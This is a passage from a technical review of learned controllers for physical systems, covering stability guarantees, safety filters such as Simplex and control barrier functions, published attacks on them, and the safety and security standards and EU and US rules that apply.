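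The proof divides the trajectory into the stretches between updates. The size of the trajectory over each stretch is at most the budget r(i) plus a constant times the disturbances during that stretch. For the sum of squared errors to be finite, the squared budgets and the squared disturbances must each have a finite sum. An adversary who persistently disturbs the system violates the last condition. Another version of the theorem allows persistent disturbances and requires only bounded budgets, but it limits only the peak error.

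The stabilised running example has a gain of 2 if the designer ignores the motor's limit. With a new controller of gain 1, the condition becomes 4|x| ≤ r(i). If the budgets r(i) start at 1 and halve each time, the error |x| must be at most 0.25 for the first update and 0.0005 for the tenth. With ordinary noise, the operator would soon have very few chances to update.

With a constant budget of 1, every update needs an error of at most 0.25, which is much more practical. But for pushes of up to 0.6, the proved limit on the error is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. The motor saturates well before the error reaches that limit, so the guarantee does not apply to the real plant.

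Updates can still improve performance. In a simulation of two robots passing through a narrow valley, the controller tried to update every two steps. Over 50 runs, its average cost was 35% lower than that of a fixed controller trained in advance, and 40% lower when the robots received sudden shocks.

An adversary can also exploit the update rule. By keeping the error above the threshold, they can block updates, including one that would correct a fault. And because the condition limits only the new controller's gain, a poisoned controller that performs badly would still pass if its gain stayed within the limit.

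### What the guarantees cost

Li and colleagues found that verification time rose from seconds to days as the number of state variables grew. The table shows their results, none of which accounts for disturbances.

| Simulated plant | State variables | Result | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and three others | 2 | Proof that the plant reaches a small set around its target | 3 to 4 seconds |
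| Cart-pole | 4 | The same | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | Proof that the plant never leaves a certain set | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | No proof, but over a million sampled runs converged | – |

For the last plant, a longer search often still found states where V violated its condition. The plant does not necessarily fail at such a state, since V may be a poor certificate. Controllers that are stable by construction avoid the long verification, but they need an accurate model and a plant that is already stable.

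The guarantees are also local, meaning they hold only for starting states inside a certified region. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)*, think a neural controller is unlikely to stabilise a plant from every starting state, and they treat the size of the certified region as a measure of the controller's quality. An operator would need to know whether the plant's state is inside that region and what to do if it isn't.

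A guarantee can make everyday performance worse. In the running example, the rule −x keeps the error within ±1 under any pushes of up to 0.8. When a coin toss decides the direction of each push, its average cost per step, including effort, is about 1.86, compared with 1.6 for the rule −0.7x. The cost of −x is therefore 16% higher in ordinary operation, but −x keeps the error within bounds under a steady push of 0.8.

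The stronger rule also tolerates less delay. If each measurement arrives one step late, −0.7x still stabilises the plant, but under −x an error oscillates forever. The proof for −x applies only if measurements arrive on time, so an adversary who can delay messages could defeat the certified rule more easily than the one it replaced.

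## Safety filters and how they fail

A safety filter sits between a learned controller and the motors, and changes a command only when that command would break a safety condition. This avoids much of the work of proving the controller safe, because the designer only has to prove that the filter works.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe the general design in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. A monitor watches the plant's state and the controller's commands, and a trusted backup replaces or adjusts a command when necessary. The safety proof does not depend on how the main controller works, so it is no harder for a larger controller and remains valid after retraining. For the same reason, a sound filter also limits the damage a poisoned controller can do. Hobbs and colleagues nevertheless advise against relying on a filter to compensate for an untrusted controller.

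### Which states are safe

A filter that intervenes only when the plant reaches its limit acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no brake can stop it in time. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that violates no safety limit, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the available actions can keep the plant within those limits.

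Suppose the plant in the running example breaks when the error reaches 3, and pushes can be as large as 0.6. The constraint set is ±3, but the safe set is only ±2, the largest interval in which the motor can keep the error despite such pushes. From an error of 2.5, a steady push of 0.6 breaks the plant in four steps, even if the motor opposes it at full strength.

### The Simplex switch

The oldest widely used design is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a verified baseline controller. The baseline takes over when the plant is about to leave the safe set.

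In the running example, suppose the unproven controller is the neural network that matches −0.7x up to an error of 1.43 and then fades to zero at 2. The backup is −1.2x with the usual clip. At each step the monitor calculates the next error that the network's command would produce under the worst push. If that error is within ±2, the command goes to the motor, and otherwise the backup acts. The network keeps control up to an error of about 1.66.

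Starting from an error of 1.5 under a steady push of 0.6, the network alone would lose control of the plant. With the switch, the error stays below 2 but doesn't settle. The backup brings it down to about 1.6, the network takes over and lets it jump to 1.9, and the cycle repeats. Hobbs and colleagues call such a filter unlatched, because it returns control as soon as the plant is back in the permitted region. A latched filter returns control only when a stricter condition is met. If the backup keeps control until the error falls below 1, which takes ten steps, the network then holds the plant at 1.2.

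A safety filter guards only against the violations it checks for. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that Simplex-style filters for cars mainly check that the vehicle avoids collisions, stays within the drivable area and can perform the manoeuvre. A command can pass all of these checks and still leave the vehicle unable to complete its mission.

### Filters that look ahead

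For a complicated plant, nobody may be able to calculate the whole safe set in advance. A look-ahead filter instead checks one state at a time, while the plant is running:

1. It predicts the state that the proposed command would produce.
2. From there, it simulates the backup controller for a fixed time.
3. It approves the command if the simulated plant violates no limit and ends in a backup set, a small set of states already known to be safe.

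A car's backup set can be the states in which it is stopped in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in midair, so its backup set may be a circle it can fly indefinitely.

The result depends on the simulation. In the running example, a simulation without pushes would approve an error of 2.5, because the backup reduces it to 2.0, then 1.4, then 0.68. But as shown above, a steady push of 0.6 breaks the plant when the error starts at 2.5. Hobbs and colleagues describe extensions that simulate a range of disturbances, and note that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise.

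### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

F-16 fighters have used a filter of this general kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. The pilot is the main controller, and the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the instructor radioed the student three times to recover before the system took over. It pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

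Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the totals at 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The latter also attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these.

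This is strong evidence that a simple automatic backup can save lives when the main controller fails without warning. But the record covers incidents with unconscious or disoriented pilots, not attacks by an adversary looking for a state the manoeuvre cannot handle. Some of the falsification tools described earlier made a simulated F-16 system of this kind fail.

### Control barrier functions

A switch replaces the whole command, even if a small correction would be enough. A control barrier function allows the filter to make only that correction. It is a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For a plant that evolves as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, the filter requires

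∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often a constant times h. The inequality allows h to fall quickly far inside the safe set, but only slowly near the boundary and not at all on it, so the plant cannot cross the boundary.

*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual optimisation problem. At every state x, the filter chooses the action u closest to the controller's command k(x) among those that satisfy the inequality. The inequality is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. With a single inequality, the solution has an explicit formula.

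The running example moves in steps, so the condition applies to the next value of h. Here h = 2 − |x|, where x is the error, and the next h must be at least half the current one, whatever the push. At an error of 1.6, h is 0.4, so the next h must be at least 0.2 and the next error at most 1.8. The network's command of −0.70 could lead to an error of 1.82, so the filter changes it to −0.72. At an error of 1.8, the filter changes the network's command from −0.35 to −0.86, while the Simplex switch would use the motor's full strength of −1.

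### Planning against a worst-case opponent

The hard part is finding a suitable h. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, derive it from a game between the controller and a disturbance that sees each action before responding. Let g(x) be the present margin to failure. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that the best controller can maintain from x against the worst opponent:

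V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V(next state) }.

A proof shows that V is a valid barrier function and that the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest possible safe set. In the running example, with the margin measured to an error of 2, V is 2 − |x| for errors between 0.6 and 2. Below 0.6, V stays at 1.4 because even a plant at rest can receive a push of 0.6.

For a robot with dozens of state variables, nobody can calculate V exactly. Oh and colleagues train neural networks to estimate V, control the robot and act as an opponent that chooses the worst disturbance. They then train the opponent further against many different controllers, so that the filter does not rely on an opponent that is effective against only one. This training requires a simulator but no equations for the robot.

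In simulation, the new filter kept a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 36 state variables, safe in all 50 trials under forces of up to 50 newtons anywhere on its torso. The robot stayed safe in 38% of trials with a switching filter and 16% with no filter. The switching filter intervened at the last moment, so small errors in its learned value mattered more. It also alternated so often between the two controllers that the robot made little progress.

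The test was unusually favourable to the new filter because the opponent was the same network that the filter used to predict disturbances, so the filter had an accurate forecast of the attack. Even for this opponent, 50 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The proof applies to the exact V, but the robot used a learned approximation of it.

### When no action satisfies the condition

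A barrier condition is useless if the motor cannot meet it. In the running example, again with h = 2 − |x|, suppose the designer requires the next h to be at least 80% of the current h. When the plant is exactly on target, h is 2, so the next error may be at most 0.4. But a push of 0.6 can exceed that whatever the motor does, so the filter has no permitted action.

Using V instead solves this. At rest V is 1.4, and 80% of that allows an error of up to 0.88. Oh and colleagues prove that a permitted action always exists for the exact V, because the best action keeps V from falling and the condition never requires more than that. Any permitted action also leads to a state with V ≥ 0, so the same argument applies at the next step.

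Another approach is to relax the condition by adding a penalised slack variable, the amount by which the filter may violate the condition. The optimisation then always has a solution, but the solution may be unsafe.

The filter in *LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) switches to a fallback controller when the optimisation has no solution or the safety margin is too small. It measures the margin by the total disturbance effort needed to make the fallback fail. In the running example, suppose the fallback is the full-strength backup and effort is the sum of the push sizes. Moving the error from 2 to 3 then takes a single push of 1.6, or a larger total if the pushes are spread over several steps. The plant can therefore withstand one push of 1.5, far above the 0.6 that the earlier filters allowed for.

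This guarantee suits short shocks, such as a person stepping in front of a robot, but is weaker against an adversary who keeps pushing. From an error of 2, a steady push of 0.7 per step adds up to more than the allowed total of 1.6 at the third step, so the guarantee does not cover this attack, which breaks the plant at the seventh step.

In simulated crowds, the method balanced safety and progress better than filters with a fixed limit on each disturbance. A low limit gave too little protection, and a high one made the robot too cautious to advance. In tests on a real Go2, the robot also avoided a drone that turned unexpectedly towards it more reliably with this method than with the other filters. As with Oh and colleagues' method, the proofs cover the exact margin, but the robots used a learned estimate of it.

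### When the parameters do not fit the setting

A filter's settings can work for one task and fail for the next. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, October 2026) demonstrated this with humanoid robots. It tested seven filters, including control barrier functions and versions with slack variables. All seven choose an action based only on the present state, without predicting whether a safe action will still exist later.

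The attacker caused failures using only ordinary task requests, without altering any software, sensor reading or motor command. The robot could safely complete either its original task or an added request, but the added request left it in a state from which the filter could no longer prevent a failure when the original task resumed.

The main cause was the escape rate, the speed at which a filter requires the robot to move back towards safety. Two opposite settings failed:

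- If the rate is too low, the robot may satisfy the condition and still collide. The condition can combine distance and speed into one number, which improves as the arm slows down, even while the arm is still approaching the obstacle. An arm that is moving fast enough hits the obstacle before it can turn around.
- If the rate is too high, the motors may be unable to achieve it. The optimisation then has no solution.

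In one case, raising the rate prevented the collision, but raising it further brought the failure back. As the arm moved, the part nearest the obstacle changed from the wrist to the elbow, which the motors could not move away as effectively. Only a narrow range of rates worked, and that range differs between tasks and obstacles.

Bao and colleagues found failures for every filter in simulation, then repeated one scenario per filter on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, using its upper body and a stationary obstacle. Each failure occurred again. In 35 simulated scenarios, their search found 3,277 failing requests, while random requests produced 1,760 failures in the same number of trials. More than a third of the random requests caused a failure, so a user could trigger one by accident.

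Bao and colleagues included only scenarios they already knew to be vulnerable, so that share does not describe robots in general. They say they cannot estimate how common such scenarios are. They also counted robots that got stuck as failures, along with collisions. The attacker knew the filter's settings and the positions of the obstacles, and the tests left out errors in the robot's own perception.

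The simplest remedy is to prevent new requests from interrupting a planned sequence of tasks, though this makes the robot less flexible. An emergency stop is less straightforward because a humanoid that freezes or moves to a fixed posture may fall over. A third option is to adjust the settings as the task and surroundings change. Bao and colleagues argue that none of these removes the underlying weakness, and that filters need to take future states into account. The value V does so in principle, but Oh and colleagues tested it on a robot that had to stay upright, not on one reaching around obstacles.

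### When the state estimate is wrong

Even a filter with the right settings can approve a dangerous command if it receives false readings. Suppose the running example's error is 2 but the sensor reports 1. The filter approves the network's command of −0.7, and a push of 0.6 takes the real error to 2.3, outside the safe set. *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024) shows that an attacker can cause this kind of failure without setting off an alarm, by making the plant appear well inside its safe region.

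Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, designed a filter for plants whose state a neural network estimates from images or other readings. The designer first sets a limit on how much an attacker can change each reading. At every step the filter then does the following:

1. A network verifier calculates every state estimate that the network could have produced from readings within that limit.
2. The filter widens this range by the network's own maximum error, which the designer has measured beforehand.
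3. It approves the controller's command only if the command is safe for every state in the range and every allowed disturbance.
4. Otherwise it applies the action with the best worst-case result.

If readings in the running example can be wrong by 0.5, the filter has to intervene from a reading of 1.46 instead of 1.66. The plant loses some freedom of movement but stays within ±2. If readings could be wrong by 2, a reading of zero could mean a true value of +2 or −2. These require opposite actions at full strength, so no single action would be safe. Rober and colleagues' proof therefore assumes that near the boundary of the safe set, one direction of control is safe for every state consistent with the reading. It also covers only plants with a single control input, or plants that can be split into such parts.

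In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing by camera, an attack on the images steered the aircraft off the runway when it had no filter, but the filter kept it on. At one point the calculated range of possible positions extended past the runway's edge, but steering fully away from the edge was safe for every position the aircraft could actually have been in. Each calculation took about 0.03 seconds, well within the 0.1 seconds between actions.

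Rober and colleagues also compared their filter with three others on a plant with one state variable, whose readings were much more sensitive to errors near one limit than near the other.

| Filter | Reading error up to 0.1 | Reading error up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition with an error bound for each state | Safe, but overcautious | Optimisation has no solution |
| Barrier condition with one maximum error everywhere | Safe, but equally cautious near both limits | Guarantees only a larger set than the safe set |
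| The same, with automatic tuning | Violates a limit | Guarantees only a larger set than the safe set |
| GUARDIAN | Safe, and cautious mainly near the sensitive limit | Safe, with more caution |

The comparison somewhat favours GUARDIAN, since the other three were designed for ordinary measurement errors rather than attacks. GUARDIAN also needs a safe set computed in advance, usually on a grid, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, of which the taxiing aircraft had three.

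More fundamentally, the guarantee applies only to attacks within the assumed limit, so it does not cover the growing offsets and replaced camera images described earlier.

### When the filter itself causes the problem

A safety filter that works as designed can still prevent a good controller from completing its task. Suppose a controller drives a robot straight towards a target, with an obstacle in the way. The filter removes the part of each command that would take the robot into the obstacle. If the robot approaches the obstacle head-on, the filter removes the whole command and the robot stops permanently.

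*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses such unwanted equilibria, the states other than the target where the filtered plant comes to rest. With the standard filter, all of them lie on the boundary of the safe set. Some are unstable, so the robot slides around the obstacle unless it arrives exactly at the equilibrium, while others are stable and attract every trajectory that starts in a surrounding region. For a plant with two state variables and one bounded obstacle, there is generally at least one unwanted equilibrium, so the best the designer can do is make it unstable.

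The filter can also create unbounded trajectories. Add a second error z to the running example, which the motor can influence only through x:

z(t+1) = 1.2z(t) + 0.2x(t).

If z is 2, it falls only when x is below −2. A controller with a strong enough motor can move x there and then bring both errors back to zero. But if a filter keeps x at −1 or above, z grows by at least 0.2z − 0.2 at every step. It reaches at least 2.20, 2.44 and 2.73 in the first three steps and keeps growing without limit. The filter's condition holds at every step, but any running cost that includes z² also grows without limit.

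Mestres and colleagues prove a general version in continuous time. For every linear plant with fewer control inputs than state variables, there is some safe set for which every controller produces unbounded trajectories from certain starting states. They also show that if the boundary of the safe set is bounded, the designer can choose α steep enough to keep all trajectories from a given bounded region bounded. In the example, the boundary x = −1 is unbounded in the z direction, so this condition doesn't hold. The remedy there is to define a safe set that also limits z and that the motor can keep the state inside.

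Tuning can help with unwanted equilibria. In work published in April 2026, Chen and colleagues tune the controller and the filter together, for linear plants with linear controllers. They simulate the filtered plant from many starting states and penalise trajectories that stay far from the target. Each update changes the controller's gains, the slope of α and the weights the filter uses to choose between corrections. A constraint keeps the unfiltered controller stable after every update, so the designer can stop the training at any point.

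They tried this on three planar problems:

| Safe region | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a disk | Two unwanted equilibria, one stable | None observed |
| Outside one round obstacle | One stable unwanted equilibrium | One, apparently unstable |
| A box with five oval obstacles | Three stable and one unstable | Only unstable ones |

After tuning, every sampled trajectory reached the target without entering a forbidden region. But the motors in these tests could push directly in every direction, and such a plant never meets the conditions for the unbounded trajectories that Mestres and colleagues describe. The tests therefore do not show whether tuning helps with those trajectories. Tuning cannot help in the example with z, because z diverges under every controller that keeps x at −1 or above.

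The tests included no disturbances either. Most undisturbed robots don't get stuck at an unstable equilibrium, because the smallest deviation carries them away from it. An adversary could use small, well-timed pushes to cancel those deviations and hold the robot in place. The robot would break no safety condition while it stood there, so the filter would not intervene.

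## Safety and security standards for learned controllers

To sell a machine with a learned controller, a manufacturer has to meet rules that mostly predate such controllers. Different committees write the safety standards, which cover faults and accidents, and the security standards, which cover intruders. Both sets of standards can fail to cover an attack that works through the plant's own dynamics, such as a steady push or a growing sensor offset.

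Technical standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator, insurer or customer requires them. EU law also gives manufacturers an incentive to follow harmonised standards, which are standards the EU has officially listed for a particular law. A product that follows one is presumed to meet that law's requirements.

| Document | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in industry | Second edition, 2010 |
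| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety | Published January 2024, contains no requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | The same subject, with requirements | Listed as in development |
| ISO 26262 | Faults in the electronics of road vehicles | Second edition, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicle functions that fall short without a fault | Published 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published December 2024 |
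| DO-178C | Aircraft software | Published 2011 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Machine learning in aircraft | Listed as a draft |
| ASTM F3269 | Runtime assurance in aircraft | Revised 2021 |
| IEC 62443 | Security of industrial control systems | Published in several parts |
| NIST SP 800-82 | Security of operational technology | Revision 3 final, revision 4 in draft |
| Joint guidance by US and allied agencies | AI in operational technology | Published December 2025, voluntary |
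| EU Machinery Regulation | Safety of machines | Applies from 20 January 2027, AI requirements to follow |
| EU AI Act | AI in general | Applies in part, high-risk duties delayed |

### Functional safety in industry

The standards for cars, machines and process plants build on IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. It defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on safety-related systems working correctly (quoted in Egawa and Mariani, 2022, *Functional Safety and AI technologies*). These systems perform safety functions, which reach or maintain a safe state. In the running example, a monitor would perform a safety function by handing control to a backup before the error leaves ±2.

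The standard has four safety integrity levels. For a function that runs continuously, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and the highest fewer than one in 100 million. These limits apply to random hardware failures. Design errors recur whenever the same conditions do, so the standard prescribes development and testing methods for them instead of a failure rate. A learned controller's weak trajectories count as design errors because they recur in the same way. For example, the rule −0.7x diverges every time it is under a steady push of 0.8.

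An adversary can also invalidate the failure probabilities calculated for hardware. Suppose a sensor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of developing an undetected fault in a given hour. The chance that two independent sensors both develop one in the same hour is 1 in 100 million. Engineers who follow IEC 61508 have to allow for faults with a common cause, such as a shared power supply. If 1% of faults affect both sensors, the probability rises to about 1 in a million. But an attacker who uses a tone to make one gyroscope resonate can disturb an identical spare in the same way. The shared portion is then 100%, and the second sensor gives no protection against the attack.

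If the hazard analysis shows that malicious action is reasonably foreseeable, the 2010 edition calls for an analysis of security threats and refers engineers to IEC 62443. It provides no method for translating the result of that analysis into an integrity level. It contains very little on AI, apart from advice against using it to correct software faults at any integrity level above the lowest.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), better known as TR 5469, covers three uses of AI:

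- AI inside a safety function;
- conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control;
- AI as a tool for designing safety functions.

A learned controller behind a safety filter is an example of the second use, provided the filter is conventional. The report also sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards are enough to assess, technology that also needs additional methods, and technology that no known methods can adequately assess. The rule −0.7x would probably fall into the first class because an engineer can check its single number, but a large network that steers from camera images would not.

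TR 5469 is descriptive, and its successor, TS 22440, will contain the requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a page by the German standards body DIN, lists the first part of TS 22440 as a project begun in February 2025, for use with existing functional safety standards. The scope published by BSI, the British standards body, includes general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. Developers will probably still need a separate security standard to cover attacks, because these considerations are weaker than requirements.

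### Road vehicles

The car industry divides hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though everything works as designed, such as when a camera misses a pedestrian in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 applies both ideas to AI, and its draft has a section on using ISO 26262 when developing AI systems.

Suppose the running example is a steering controller and the steady push of 0.8 comes from the wind. ISO 26262 addresses hazards caused by malfunctions, so it barely applies here, where nothing has malfunctioned. Under ISO 21448, the wind is a triggering condition, and the developer must search for such conditions and reduce the risk they pose.

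If a person causes the same push on purpose, it is much less clear which standard applies. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard, covers attacks on a car's electronics, which this attacker hasn't touched. The developer could still treat the push as a triggering condition, but would normally judge it by how often it occurs in traffic, where an unbroken run of pushes in one direction is very rare.

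The poisoned cruise control described earlier raises the same difficulty. The security team handles tampering with the tuning data, but another car triggers the attack by rhythmically braking and accelerating. A safety engineer would regard that as ordinary traffic, and a security engineer might not consider it at all. Neither team has a clear duty to look for the resonance that connects the altered data to the trigger.

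### Aircraft

DO-178C requires developers to trace software to written requirements and to test it until the tests have exercised the code's structure as thoroughly as its criticality demands. This evidence proves little about a neural network. Nobody can write a requirement for a single weight. Tests can also exercise every line of code whichever network is running, because the same short program can run any network from a file of weights. In the running example, that program could run either the clipped rule or the network that fades to zero, even though the second can bring the plant back from far fewer states.

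SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed existing aviation standards for this kind of mismatch and outlined what a new standard would need. A joint committee of SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, is writing that standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. Slides from SAE International (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but the committee's EUROCAE page lists a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

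A network with fixed weights always computes the same output for the same input, although the same page describes AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic. The harder problem for certification is that nobody can work out from the weights what the network will do in an untested state.

ASTM F3269 lets designers avoid much of this problem. It is a standard practice for runtime assurance, the monitor-and-backup design described earlier. The detailed safety evidence then covers the monitor and the backup, although both still depend on accurate sensor readings.

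EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Lawmakers have since tied aviation more closely to the EU AI Act. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lists seven articles of the civil aviation regulation that now oblige the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules on AI safety components. Aviation authorities keep their own certification and enforcement procedures.

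Aircraft makers deal with attackers under separate documents, mainly DO-326A. Its definition of the threat includes malware and forged data but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. So it covers a false reading that arrives through a data link, but not necessarily one that an attacker causes by disturbing the sensor.

### Security rules for industrial plants

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that run physical equipment. IEC 62443 is the main international standard for protecting it. Its four security levels differ in the threats they are meant to stop, from accidental violations to attacks by a skilled team with large resources. Operators divide a plant into zones according to risk and control the connections between them.

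*Beyond the IT Checklist* (Jablonski, Wells and colleagues, 2026), a George Mason University study, counts IEC 62443 among the few security standards that link protective measures to physical consequences. The standard requires equipment to fail into a safe state, but it has little to do with control theory. For example, it requires a control system to be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state, such as switched off or held at the last good value, if an attack prevents normal operation.

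That works for a conveyor belt, which stops. In the running example, neither switching the motor off nor holding the last command is safe. From an error of 1, switching the motor off lets the error pass 3 in seven steps, and holding the last command of −0.7 drives it past −3 in six. Every constant command fails this way unless the error is exactly where that command balances it, so an unstable plant needs another working controller to take over.

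In the United States, many operators rely on a security guide from NIST, the national standards institute. NIST isn't a regulator and its guidance is voluntary, as one of its engineers notes in National Academies' *The Gates Are Open* (2024). The latest final version of the guide is the third revision, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* by Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023). In January 2026, NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed new or expanded guidance on AI and machine learning for the fourth revision. NIST announced the draft of that revision on 21 September. The announcement, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), highlights asset management, network monitoring and zero trust, and its list of changes doesn't mention AI. The comment period ended on 30 November.

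Zero trust means treating the network as if an intruder were already inside, and continuously checking every user, device and message. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports on zero trust guidance that the US National Security Agency issued in October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security* describes an earlier guide, which warns that operators cannot simply transfer methods from office networks to equipment that is old, hard to monitor and has to keep running. Even well-adapted identity checks would not stop a genuine sensor with tampered firmware from adding a growing offset to its readings.

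### Official guidance on AI in operational technology

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the official guidance that deals most directly with learned components in industrial plants. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies, and together the nine represent seven countries. The guidance is voluntary. It notes that existing international AI standards mostly suit office and business systems.

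The agencies recommend that operators:

- include data poisoning and adversarial inputs in their threat models, and attack their own AI systems to find weaknesses;
- test first on separate equipment, then with real hardware in the loop, before using the system in production;
- log the AI system's inputs and outputs;
- keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

They also advise that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these plants.

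Two of the recommendations are hard to apply to a feedback controller. The first is to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. A human cannot approve each action of a fast controller. If the controller in the running example acts 100 times a second, a steady push of 0.8 takes the error past 3 in 0.12 seconds.

The second is to set thresholds at which the plant returns to a system without AI, but the guidance doesn't include a method for choosing them. As with any safety filter, the backup has to take over while the motor can still keep the plant within its limits, and an operator can find that point only by analysing the plant's dynamics.

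### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. It lists data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err. The stealthy sensor attacks described earlier fit the last item poorly, because the controller responds correctly to false readings. The general duty to resist manipulation should still cover them. But the article sets no limit on how far an attacker may move the plant from its intended state, and it prescribes no test.

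These duties don't apply yet because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Stand-alone systems include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The postponement gives the EU's standards committee time to finish the standards that companies will use to learn how to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Act takes full effect in 2028.

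Even if a learned controller counts as a high-risk component, an independent body won't necessarily assess it. According to the recitals of the European Union's amendment, the manufacturer can still rely on harmonised standards instead where the law on the product allows it.

The recitals also confirm that a system meeting the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on products with digital elements, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. How much this protects a learned controller will depend on whether manufacturers examine poisoned data and hostile inputs as carefully as they examine passwords and software updates.

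### Machines under EU law

The amendment also took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts (secondary legislation), which must apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, human oversight, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act. According to the Council's announcement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission must also publish guidance on how to comply with the least possible burden.

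Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* calls the interim a two-year limbo. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. It also argues that technical standards cannot create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, notes that lawmakers meant to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, and that the effect depends on what the delegated acts contain.

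The Machinery Regulation's requirements for control systems include several that are relevant to learned controllers. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that would lead to a hazardous situation. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space. Nothing a machine learns may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. Social Europe therefore overstates the gap when it says the regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations.

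The first of these requirements addresses the attacker and the physical hazard together, which few of the other documents do. Manufacturers will probably disagree about which attacks are reasonably foreseeable, although each published attack makes it harder for them to claim ignorance. The term "self-evolving" is also awkward because it fits a controller that keeps learning in service better than one whose weights the manufacturer fixed before sale.

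### What US policy requires during an attack

Jablonski and colleagues examined 292 US policy documents issued between 2000 and 2025 to find out what counts as reasonable care for systems that can cause physical harm. They classified each document's main requirement by type and assigned it to one of four phases that NIST uses to describe resilience. The table shows the 125 obligations that concern physical systems.

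| Phase | Obligations | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate an attack | 68 | Administration (23), engineering requirements (17) |
| Withstand it | 46 | Checklists of security controls (29), engineering requirements (12) |
| Recover from it | 8 | Reporting and coordination (7) |
| Adapt afterwards | 3 | Engineering requirements (2) |

Of the 46 duties to withstand an attack, 40 refer to another standard instead of stating what the system must be able to do. Twelve of these refer to engineering standards such as IEC 62443 or the maritime rules on cyber risk. The other 28 (61% of the 46) refer to generic IT catalogues such as NIST SP 800-53, which require measures like audit trails, password rules and protected network boundaries, but no hazard analysis to justify them. The operator in the running example could adopt every measure in such a catalogue and still have a controller that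 diverges under a push of 0.8.

Most recovery duties require the operator to inform the government or follow an organisational plan. The only engineering requirement in the recovery phase concerns audit logs. An operator can therefore fulfil its recovery duties without showing that the plant can return to a safe state when its computers fail.

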